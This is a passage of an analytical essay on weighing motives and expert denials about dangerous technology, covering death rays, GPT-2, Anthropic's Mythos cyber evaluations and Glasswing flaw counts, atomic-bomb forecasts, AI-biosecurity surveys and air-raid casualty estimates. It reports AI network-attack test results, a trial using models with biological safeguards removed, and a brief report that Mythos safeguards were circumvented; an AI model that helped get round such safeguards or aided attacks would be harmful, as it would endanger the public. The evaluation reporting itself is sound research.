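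Inskip wanted to look effective without giving away a secret, and Burnett presumably wanted a good story. Fanning had no obvious reason to exaggerate and probably misread a newspaper summary. Holman found the mistake by looking up the speech in Hansard, which would have worked whatever anyone's motives were.

The story also had a real basis. Holman thinks Inskip was hinting at radar, which had already worked in trials on the Suffolk coast. A reader who dismissed the whole report as sensationalism would have been right about the ray but missed a real advance in air defence. The London correspondent of the Devon and Exeter Gazette came closer, writing that most people took Inskip to mean more fighters working with better searchlights, rangefinders and guns.

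Fanning suggests that officials deliberately encouraged talk of rays to reassure the public and hide the work on radar. Holman discusses the idea in Airminded's *Caligula's horse's death ray — II* but leaves open whether anyone intended the confusion. Fanning's evidence for the deception is a press release from July 1945, when officials had a motive to present a lucky misunderstanding as a plan.

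### An announcement from Moscow

On 19 January 1939 the Melbourne Argus briefly reported that the Soviet Union had announced a death ray. In Airminded's *Bluff and bluster*, Holman suggests a possible motive, since a country without friends might gain from a little misdirection about its defences. But he doesn't know whether Soviet officials made the claim or whether someone garbled it on the way to Australia, in which case their motive wouldn't explain the report.

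T. H. Laby, professor of natural philosophy at the University of Melbourne, answered in the next day's Argus. He said that people had claimed a death ray "over and over again" and that there had never been any substance in it. He added that physicists knew the whole range of electromagnetic waves, from the longest radio waves to the shortest X-rays, and that none could work as a death ray at any intensity anyone could produce. He allowed that X-rays and sound might kill in theory, but not in practice.

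Laby doesn't discuss Soviet motives in the passages Holman quotes, and he didn't need to, because his answer applies equally well whether the claim came from a bluff, an honest mistake or a garbled telegram. Like Watson-Watt's calculation, his answer holds only for the equipment of the time.

### Interested people who were right

Watson-Watt had much the same financial motive as Matthews, since both wanted the Air Ministry to pay for their work. When he told the ministry that radio detection was promising, he was recommending research that his own laboratory was well placed to do. He later ran a much larger research station, received a knighthood in 1942 and was awarded about £50,000 after the war. Much of this was foreseeable in 1935, but anyone who dismissed radar for that reason would have been wrong. The ministry dealt with his conflict of interest by asking him to detect a real bomber.

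Watson-Watt could have requested money to study death rays, but he reported that they wouldn't work. This part of his advice deserves extra weight, as does any admission that goes against the speaker's interest.

Motives are also easy to misread. The physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, then assigned it to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. Someone who knew only about the application could conclude that he was trying to get rich.

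At most, these cases show that a motive for making a claim is a reason to have someone else test it. The motive may also suggest what to check first, because a seller is more likely to overstate a product's performance than to understate it.

### GPT-2

When an AI company warns that its own product is dangerous, it also advertises the product, because the warning implies that the product is capable. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on many subjects. It said it would hold back the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, and it released a version less than a tenth of the size instead. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype and complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have.

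OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full version in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent computer science graduates had built their own copy using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

GPT-2 seems to have done little harm. The broader forecast, that people would use language models for spam, impersonation and fake news, came true within a few years, with much more capable models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but neither the investment nor the later spam shows whether OpenAI's original warning was sincere. Someone who dismissed it as marketing would have been roughly right about GPT-2 but would have failed to anticipate the misuse of later models.

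### Mythos

Anthropic made a similar announcement on 7 April 2026, with much larger claims. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that look after important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use, after which they would have to pay, so the organisations it was warning were also potential customers.

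Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports the best-known accusation. Altman had a motive too, because OpenAI, which he heads, introduced its own cybersecurity model that April (Nolan 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). He was already running OpenAI when it released the last and largest version of GPT-2.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no rival model to sell, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. A test could settle this claim, but not the remark about PR.

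The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the task of Britain's AI Security Institute was to find out whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a real step up, not to judge Anthropic's motives. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

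Mythos failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

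This is good evidence that Mythos was better at attacking networks than the models before it. It doesn't fully answer Schneier, who was writing about finding flaws and wrote in June, when Mythos had stronger competition. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also substantially exceeded the institute's earlier trend.

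### Counting the repairs

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has compared Anthropic's claims with Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Its researcher Patrick Garrity writes in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the lack of evidence at the launch made him wonder whether the project was mostly marketing. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's count of them:

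- 217 marked fixed
- 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

The 4,866 are 92% of the valid entries. Poireault puts that share at almost 13%, but 13% is their share of all 37,966 findings that Anthropic's models had produced, most of which nobody has checked.

The figure of 217 is also too low as a count of repairs. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) listed 629 flaws as patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity found just 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's figure rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Neither count includes partners' repairs to their own products. Anthropic says one partner, Palo Alto Networks, put out a release with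 over five times as many patches as usual.

Even so, 629 is only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported. That share mostly reflects how fast people can work, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, decide whether it matters, and write and release a repair. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's reviewers had checked about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates, and blamed a shortage of human capacity. An attacker with the same model could exploit an unrepaired flaw without waiting for a maintainer. The low count is therefore a good reason to doubt that Glasswing is protecting open-source software quickly, but it gives little reason to doubt that Mythos can find flaws.

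The 37,966 findings are poor evidence of capability too, because they include every unchecked guess. The findings that people checked are more useful. Security firms working with Anthropic confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed, or 94.2%. The firms counted real bugs as confirmed even if someone had already reported them or maintainers would probably never fix them. They also gave priority to the flaws that looked most serious, so the rate may be much lower for the rest.

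Maintainers have been less impressed. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In November his team received reports of 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a security flaw by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. Anthropic had itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. These results also come from a single program, which can't represent all others.

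Garrity also found that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers called 51.3% critical or high. One would expect a seller to err in this direction, though Garrity suspects that Claude simply lacked expert instructions on how to rate severity. He accepts that AI is good at finding flaws but doubts that Anthropic's model is special.

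Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck ends its article by advertising its own products. He runs an AI flaw-finding project himself, and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws it found. Nobody has to decide which of them is more honest, because anyone can repeat the calculations. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger is a hash, so outsiders can check the details of a flaw against it once Anthropic publishes them. This partly answers Schneier's complaint, but only for flaws whose details have been published.

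### Reasons to play a danger down

Reassurance can be as self-interested as a warning. In the late 1930s the British government had good reason to want people calm, since it considered panic one of the main dangers of bombing. In March 1939 H. G. Wells wrote that "air-mines", explosives drifting under balloons, had made it possible to "cancel out the air", and that spending on shelters was corrupt or stupid. Londoners needed those shelters eighteen months later. Holman knows of no British air-mine at the time Wells wrote, and wonders whether an official had spread the rumour to boost confidence.

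AI companies also have strong reasons to call their products safe, because a dangerous product attracts regulators and may be harder to sell. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *Mythos stories*, describe what happened in June, after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the American government that someone had found a way around the safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access to both models. Frightening people is therefore a risky way to market an AI model. This makes marketing a somewhat less convincing explanation for companies' warnings, though a company might still judge the publicity worth the risk.

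In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the think tank CSIS relies almost entirely on motive. He writes that the question about people who call AI an existential threat is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why they say it. His answers include memories of the nuclear arms race, lost faith in democratic government and the large audience for frightening stories. All of these may well be true, but people would have the same memories and taste for frightening stories if the threat were real. Lewis worries that fear of AI will lead to rules that hold back the economy. A critic could use that worry to explain away his essay, but would also learn little about AI by doing so.

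## Weighing expert denials: atomic energy from 1933 to 1941

A denial is hard to dismiss when it comes from a leading expert with no commercial interest in the matter. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's foremost nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped to use atomic energy were talking moonshine. Less than twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who worry about AI often cite this to show that experts can be confidently wrong, though Rutherford's claim was narrower than most retellings suggest, and some of his colleagues made worse mistakes.

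### What Rutherford ruled out

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quotes the New York Times version of Rutherford's remark. In that version, he criticised anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Judging by the extract on Today in Science History, the Times of London left out this qualification. According to the physics blog Backreaction (2011), the journal Nature also left it out and called such hopes "the merest moonshine".

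Rutherford was talking about an experiment from his own laboratory. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium, and each nucleus they hit split in two and released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV). One MeV is the energy a proton gains from a million volts. But a nucleus is tiny and repels protons, because both have a positive charge. Rutherford later said that only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus successfully, so with protons of 1 MeV each:

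energy in = 100,000,000 × 1 MeV = 100,000,000 MeV

energy out = 17 MeV

The machine used about six million times as much energy as it released, so even a thousandfold improvement would have left it useless as a source of power. The calculation therefore had a wide margin for error, as did Watson-Watt's about the death ray.

The calculation applies only to charged particles. James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, discovered the neutron in 1932. It has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. In January 1936 Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way of "producing slow neutrons in quantity with little expenditure of energy". Three years later, fission provided a way. Around 1930 Rutherford had also told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence.

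Rutherford wasn't always so careful. In a letter of 1922 he argued that if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". This argument would rule out every method, including ones nobody had thought of, but it doesn't hold, because engineers can purify and arrange materials in ways that nature seldom does. Otto Frisch made much the same mistake in 1939, when he took the existence of uranium deposits as a sign that a chain reaction was impossible. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago.

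### Einstein, Bohr and Millikan

Albert Einstein gave a reason similar to Rutherford's, comparing splitting atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. After he spoke in Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local newspaper announced that he had "spiked" the hope of atomic energy.

Everyone faced the problem that charged particles rarely hit a nucleus, but Niels Bohr gave a different reason for doubting atomic energy. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". He argued that when a particle, even a neutron, enters a nucleus, its energy spreads among all the particles already there, so the nucleus wouldn't explode without a far more violent impact than anyone could produce. Hardly anyone quotes Bohr's denial, but it was a worse forecast than Rutherford's because it covered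 neutron bombardment, the method that eventually worked.

The American physicist Robert Millikan made the strongest denial, writing in 1930 that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that people were powerless to do any titanic physical damage. He had some evidence, since measurements of atomic weights showed that only the heavy elements, which make up less than 1% of all matter, would release energy by breaking apart. But 1% of the matter people can mine is an enormous amount, and he ignored the energy that light elements release when they join together.

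The best forecast from these years seems to be Lev Landau's. Rudolf Peierls recalled that somebody asked the Soviet theorist in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau said it looked that way with charged particles, but if somebody found a reaction that started with a neutron and released more neutrons, "one is all set".

### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, was already thinking along these lines. By his own account, Rutherford's speech annoyed him, and while crossing a street in September 1933 he realized that a large enough lump of an element could sustain a chain reaction if the element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed. Historians dispute the exact timing.

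The growth of a chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each reaction releases. If each reaction sets off two more, the first 80 rounds involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, or half a kilogram of uranium, compared with just 80 nuclei if each sets off only one.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein goes through it on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and finds a good idea surrounded by confusion. Szilard was right that neutrons could carry a chain reaction, and he mentioned that one neutron might release two. But his main example was a chain of the slow kind:

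1. A carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one.
2. A beryllium nucleus absorbs the single neutron and releases a double one, which goes on to the next carbon nucleus.

Nobody had observed a double neutron. The two steps together would release about 3.3 MeV, roughly a sixtieth of what fission releases. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two separate ones, but that reaction uses 1.67 MeV each time. He had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed.

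Wellerstein concludes that in 1934 or 1935 it was completely reasonable to dismiss Szilard's patent as too speculative. A commenter on the blog objects that Szilard wasn't being a crank, since Rutherford had suggested double neutrons in 1920. Wellerstein replies that patenting a process that depends on a particle is different from speculating about the particle. He seems right about the patent, but a physicist could have doubted it and still tested the idea behind it. Szilard wanted to try the elements one by one to see which gave off extra neutrons, but British physicists weren't enthusiastic. A passage he cut from his application named uranium and thorium as promising, though he didn't expect them to split.

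Szilard also pestered Rutherford with an earlier scheme that relied on charged particles, and later said he had been thrown out of Rutherford's office. By the last days of 1938 Szilard had lost faith himself, and he wrote to the Admiralty, which held his secret patent, asking to withdraw it because indium, the latest element he had hoped would work, had failed. A month later he telegraphed them to disregard the letter.

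### What fission changed

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium, so the nucleus must have split. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls the result "totally unexpected". Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium since 1934 and had split it without realising. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed it up.

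Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, explained how a uranium nucleus could split. A neutron makes the nucleus wobble like a drop of liquid until it stretches and breaks. Each split releases about 200 MeV, and a neutron with almost no energy can start it. Rutherford's objection about wasted energy would no longer apply if fission also supplied the neutrons needed to sustain it.

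Teams in Paris and New York measured the number of new neutrons released by each split in March and April 1939, and their results met Landau's condition. Their averages ranged from 2 to 3.5, and the correct figure is about 2.5. A chain reaction needs at least one of those neutrons to split another nucleus, so it can continue even if up to 60% of them are lost.

Badash and colleagues show how quickly physicists changed their minds. Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons. The Paris team published its figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission on 22 April. Two German chemists wrote to their War Office about explosives on 24 April, a British minister asked colleagues to secure Belgian uranium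 on 26 April, and a German government conference on uranium met on 29 April.

Most scientists who saw that a bomb was conceivable still thought it was a long way off. The chapter *Statement Of The Problem* in the official American report of 1945 describes an "instinctive feeling among many scientists" that atomic power might never be achieved. Bohr had a stronger reason for doubt. He had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. On 16 April he told colleagues at Princeton that "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb". The American project eventually cost two billion dollars, so he was roughly right about the effort required, but he wrongly assumed that no country would undertake it.

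People who believed in atomic energy also made mistakes. In May 1939 William Laurence of the New York Times claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. The physicist Wendell Furry had just dismissed, correctly, the idea of blowing up the whole world as "eyewash".

### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on fission so that Germany wouldn't learn from them. Around 1 February 1939 he proposed this to Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

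Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this exchange in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their two main lessons are that people can sometimes see that a technology is possible before nearly everyone else does, and that even a great expert's first reaction is a poor guide to a drastic change. They suspect that Fermi had no physical argument and that the idea felt crazy to him. They argue that a 10% chance isn't remote, without claiming that every remote danger deserves attention. They also give Fermi credit for changing his behaviour before a chain reaction existed.

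One event can't refute Fermi's forecast of 10%. If he made twenty such forecasts, about two should come true, and nobody has collected the other nineteen. The chain reaction he achieved in December 1942 is weak evidence against his judgement. It favours a forecaster who had said 50% over Fermi by a factor of five, and over someone who had said one in 100,000 by a factor of 50,000.

The timing also makes Fermi's answer easier to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their story in 1933 and refer to Hitler as Germany's new chancellor, which makes Fermi seem slower than he was. He gave his answer within weeks of hearing about fission, before anyone had measured whether it released neutrons. By March 1939 there was evidence that it did, and he agreed to delay publication.

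Even so, 10% was probably too low given what physicists already knew. A uranium nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains at least 144 neutrons. It can split into barium and krypton, whose heaviest stable forms have 82 and 50 neutrons, so at least 12 are left over. Most of these could turn into protons inside the fragments, but it was reasonable to expect a few to escape, as Oppenheimer saw almost at once. Fermi also communicated his view badly. Most people would take "remote possibility" to mean much less than one in ten, and he gave the 10% figure only because Rabi asked.

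Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to say that an expert's dismissal shouldn't make anyone certain that a danger isn't real. But this history isn't evidence for any particular danger from AI. In 1939 the evidence for the bomb came from measurements of neutrons, and a warning about AI needs evidence of its own.

### Tizard's odds and a pound of uranium

Henry Tizard, whose committee had backed radar, was much more sceptical than Fermi. In the spring of 1939 he put the odds against a uranium bomb at 100,000 to 1. Anyone who gives such odds is claiming that he could make 100,000 equally confident denials and be wrong about once. Nobody knew enough about uranium to justify that confidence, since published estimates of the number of neutrons still differed by almost a factor of two and nobody had measured how pure uranium-235 behaved. Tizard was an excellent judge of radar, and his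 overconfidence about uranium fits Wise's finding that expertise does little for the accuracy of forecasts.

His old rival Lindemann was also doubtful, but he gave a time frame. Churchill wrote to the air minister in August 1939, on Lindemann's advice, that nobody would be able to use nuclear fission on a large scale for several years. The United States dropped the first atomic bomb six years later.

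In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, who were both refugees at the University of Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Physicists had mostly been thinking about ordinary uranium, in tons. Einstein's famous letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 had warned of a bomb that might be too heavy for an aircraft and would have to go by boat. The calculation was short:

1. Fast neutrons would split uranium-235 nearly every time they hit a nucleus, and would travel about 2.6 cm before doing so. Both of these were guesses.
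2. With 2.3 new neutrons from each split, a sphere can sustain the reaction if its radius is about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
3. Such a sphere has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres. At 15 grams per cubic centimetre, it weighs roughly 600 grams, a little over a pound.

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* warned that a "super-bomb" would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city.

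The figure of a pound was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 52 kilograms, nearly 90 times as much, because fast neutrons split the nuclei much less readily than Frisch and Peierls had assumed. The true radius is only about four times theirs, but the weight grows with the cube of the radius.

Their conclusion held despite the mistake, because an aircraft can carry 52 kilograms of uranium as easily as one pound. If they had been wrong by a factor of 10,000, a bomb would have needed six tonnes of uranium-235, which nobody could have produced. The error made the bomb look much cheaper than it was, which may have helped persuade people. It is hard to know whether Britain would have pursued a project that needed 52 kilograms.

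Mark Oliphant, the professor of physics at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Tizard, who set up a committee despite the odds he had given against a bomb. George Thomson chaired the group, later known as the MAUD committee, and its members included Chadwick, Cockcroft and Oliphant. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), it first met on 10 April 1940 and approved its two reports on 15 July 1941. The members wrote that they had begun with "more scepticism than belief". Fifteen months of measurements and engineering studies convinced them that a bomb would work, that it would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and that the material could be ready by the end of 1943.

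These estimates were closer but still too optimistic. The committee thought a £5 million plant could produce a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so the same plant would have supplied one roughly every two months. The committee also underestimated the explosion. Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* explains that it relied on the physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who calculated that a 10-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT but produce the blast of only 300 to 500 tons. The Hiroshima explosion was equivalent to about 15,000 tons.

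### Three questions for a denial

These cases suggest three questions, which are an inference from the history and not a method that any of the physicists used:

1. Does the denial rule out a mechanism, or only today's means?
2. What finding would overturn it?
3. Has anyone made that finding?

| Denial | What it ruled out | Finding that would overturn it | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, 1930 | Any dangerous release of atomic energy | A heavy nucleus that people can split | December 1938 |
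| Rutherford, 1933 | Power by the means then available | A cheap supply of neutrons | Spring 1939 |
| Einstein, 1934 | Power from firing particles at atoms | A reaction that supplies its own particles | Spring 1939 |
| Bohr, 1936 | Practical energy from any known reaction | A nucleus that splits after a gentle impact | December 1938 |
| Fermi, February 1939 | Nothing, since he allowed 10% | Neutrons from fission | March 1939 |
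| Bohr, April 1939 | A bomb without a whole country's effort | An easy way to separate uranium-235 | Not during the war |
| Tizard, 1939 | A bomb, at 100,000 to 1 | A bomb that needs only a small amount of uranium-235 | March 1940 |

Rutherford's denial was true when he made it and for more than five years after. Someone who repeated it in May 1939 would have been using a true statement to support a false conclusion. A denial about what present methods can do therefore needs a date. The date matters more for AI because the systems change every few months. "AI can't help a beginner grow a virus" might accurately summarize a test of last year's models but be little evidence about this year's.

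A denial that includes no mechanism or finding is much less useful. James Lewis's remark that people who call AI an existential threat are simply not right gives a reader nothing to check. The same questions apply to warnings, since someone who expects disaster should be able to say what result would make it less likely.

### Experts on AI and biology

The closest recent parallel to the physicists' forecasts is a survey about biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, between December 2024 and February 2025 (dates from a Time article reprinted by Wish Pittsburgh). Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

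For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. It then asked how their answers would change if AI systems had reached various capabilities. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance to begin with, and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That median fell to 0.4% if AI companies added safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

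The experts also predicted when AI would reach each capability, and most thought it wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, so most of them were wrong by at least five years. On the same test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. But the researchers tested the human teams only after the survey, so the experts couldn't have known exactly what score AI had to beat.

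The experts' figure of 1.5% does not necessarily describe the risk now, because they gave it for a world in which they thought passing the test would be a remarkable achievement. Now that a system has passed so early, it is reasonable to think either that the danger is closer than they thought or that the test was a weaker sign of danger. A later survey gives some support to the second view. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 people after o3's result, using a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and the respondents' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

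The same 77 people made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use the internet only, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before learning the results, the forecasters predicted how many would complete all three tasks:

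| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to about five people without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit or handicap. But an increase as large as the forecasters expected looks unlikely for those models given these results. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, though there were only 17 of them.

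Experts both underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult written questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner at the bench. This is consistent with Wise's finding that people predict a technology better than its effects. The trial supports a denial like Rutherford's, limited to the models of mid-2025, to beginners and to eight weeks. A clear gap between the groups in a repeat with newer models would overturn it. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

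## Estimating the harm: air-raid casualties

In 1937 British officials estimated that German air raids might kill 600,000 civilians in the first sixty days of a war. Bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole of the Second World War. The officials were right that German bombers could reach London, but they overestimated how many people the bombs would kill.

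Much of the error came from the casualty multiplier, the assumed number of people killed and injured per ton of bombs. Richard Titmuss traced its history in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the official account of Britain's wartime social services.

### Where the fifty came from

In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planners, looked at the sixteen German night raids on London in 1917–18. These raids had killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff thought the aircraft had dropped 21 tons of bombs:

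(270 + 818) / 21 ≈ 52 casualties per ton

The planners rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. In the chapter *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss gives two other rates from the same war: 121 casualties per ton for two daylight raids on London, and 16 for the whole country. Choosing the night raids was reasonable, because the Air Staff wanted a figure for a crowded city and two daylight raids were little evidence.

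However, sixteen raids were not many either, and Titmuss lists several faults in the figures in *The Expected Consequences*. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter in the East End had caused another 28. There would be shells and crushes in the next war too, but there was no reason to expect them to increase in step with the weight of German bombs. The official history of the air war, published in 1935, also put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. With both corrections, the rate falls by about a quarter:

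(1,088 − 158) / 24.5 ≈ 38 casualties per ton

Two of the sixteen raids accounted for over 40% of the casualties. The bombing of a printing works in Long Acre killed 38 people and injured 85. Leaving it out would lower the rate to 33, but that would be a mistake, because bombs would sometimes hit crowded buildings in the next war too.

The Air Staff also exaggerated the share of casualties who would die. It assumed a third, but the share in these raids was 25%, so the assumption raised the expected deaths by about a third. Casualties per ton would also soon have fallen under heavy bombing, because fewer people would have been living on each acre as Londoners died, fled or went to hospitals elsewhere.

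### Multiplying by fifty

Forecasts of the weight of bombs rose sharply between the wars, but officials kept estimating casualties at 50 per ton. In 1924 planners expected 100 tons on London on the first day of a war, 75 on the second and 50 a day after that. By 1934 the Air Staff expected up to 150 tons a day, and by 1937 it expected 644, with perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours.

The 644 tons came from a fairly careful calculation. The Air Staff started with the 1,710 bombers it thought Germany would have by April 1939, which could carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, then deducted more for British defences, bad weather, forced landings and other losses.

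The Committee of Imperial Defence estimated 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured when it was considering how much compensation the government might have to pay. At 50 casualties per ton, causing those 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days, which is close to the Air Staff's figure.

By then most senior officials in the civil departments didn't know where the figure of 50 had come from. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it with the Air Staff, and had to work out how many hospital beds it implied. Titmuss thinks the experts who made these estimates knew they were speculative, but the people who used them tended to treat them as facts.

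At the end of 1938 the Home Office made the multiplier worse by raising it to 72 casualties per ton. The figure came from raids on Barcelona that March, in which 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. The department arbitrarily classed half of the other 2,000 as badly injured and half as slightly injured, so it assumed that each ton would kill 24 people, badly injure 24 and slightly injure 24.

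About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole Spanish war. They showed that 730 tons of bombs had fallen on Barcelona and caused about 12,600 casualties, or 17.2 per ton. If both sets of figures are right, the March raids accounted for 6% of the bombs and 24% of the casualties, and the other raids averaged about 14 casualties per ton. The Home Office had based its rate on a few of the worst days. Titmuss couldn't tell from the files who saw the new figures or what they made of them. The new rate turned out to be almost exactly right for British cities.

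### What 36,000 tons would have done

In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss estimates that a ton of high explosive on a large British city caused 15 to 20 casualties in 1940–41, including four or five deaths. If the 36,000 tons had all fallen on large cities, they would have caused:

- 36,000 × 15 to 20 = 540,000 to 720,000 casualties
- 36,000 × 4 to 5 = 144,000 to 180,000 deaths

A forecast with the right multiplier would therefore still have predicted more than twice as many deaths in two months as Britain suffered in the whole war. The wrong multiplier accounts for a factor of about three, so the rest of the overestimate must have other causes.

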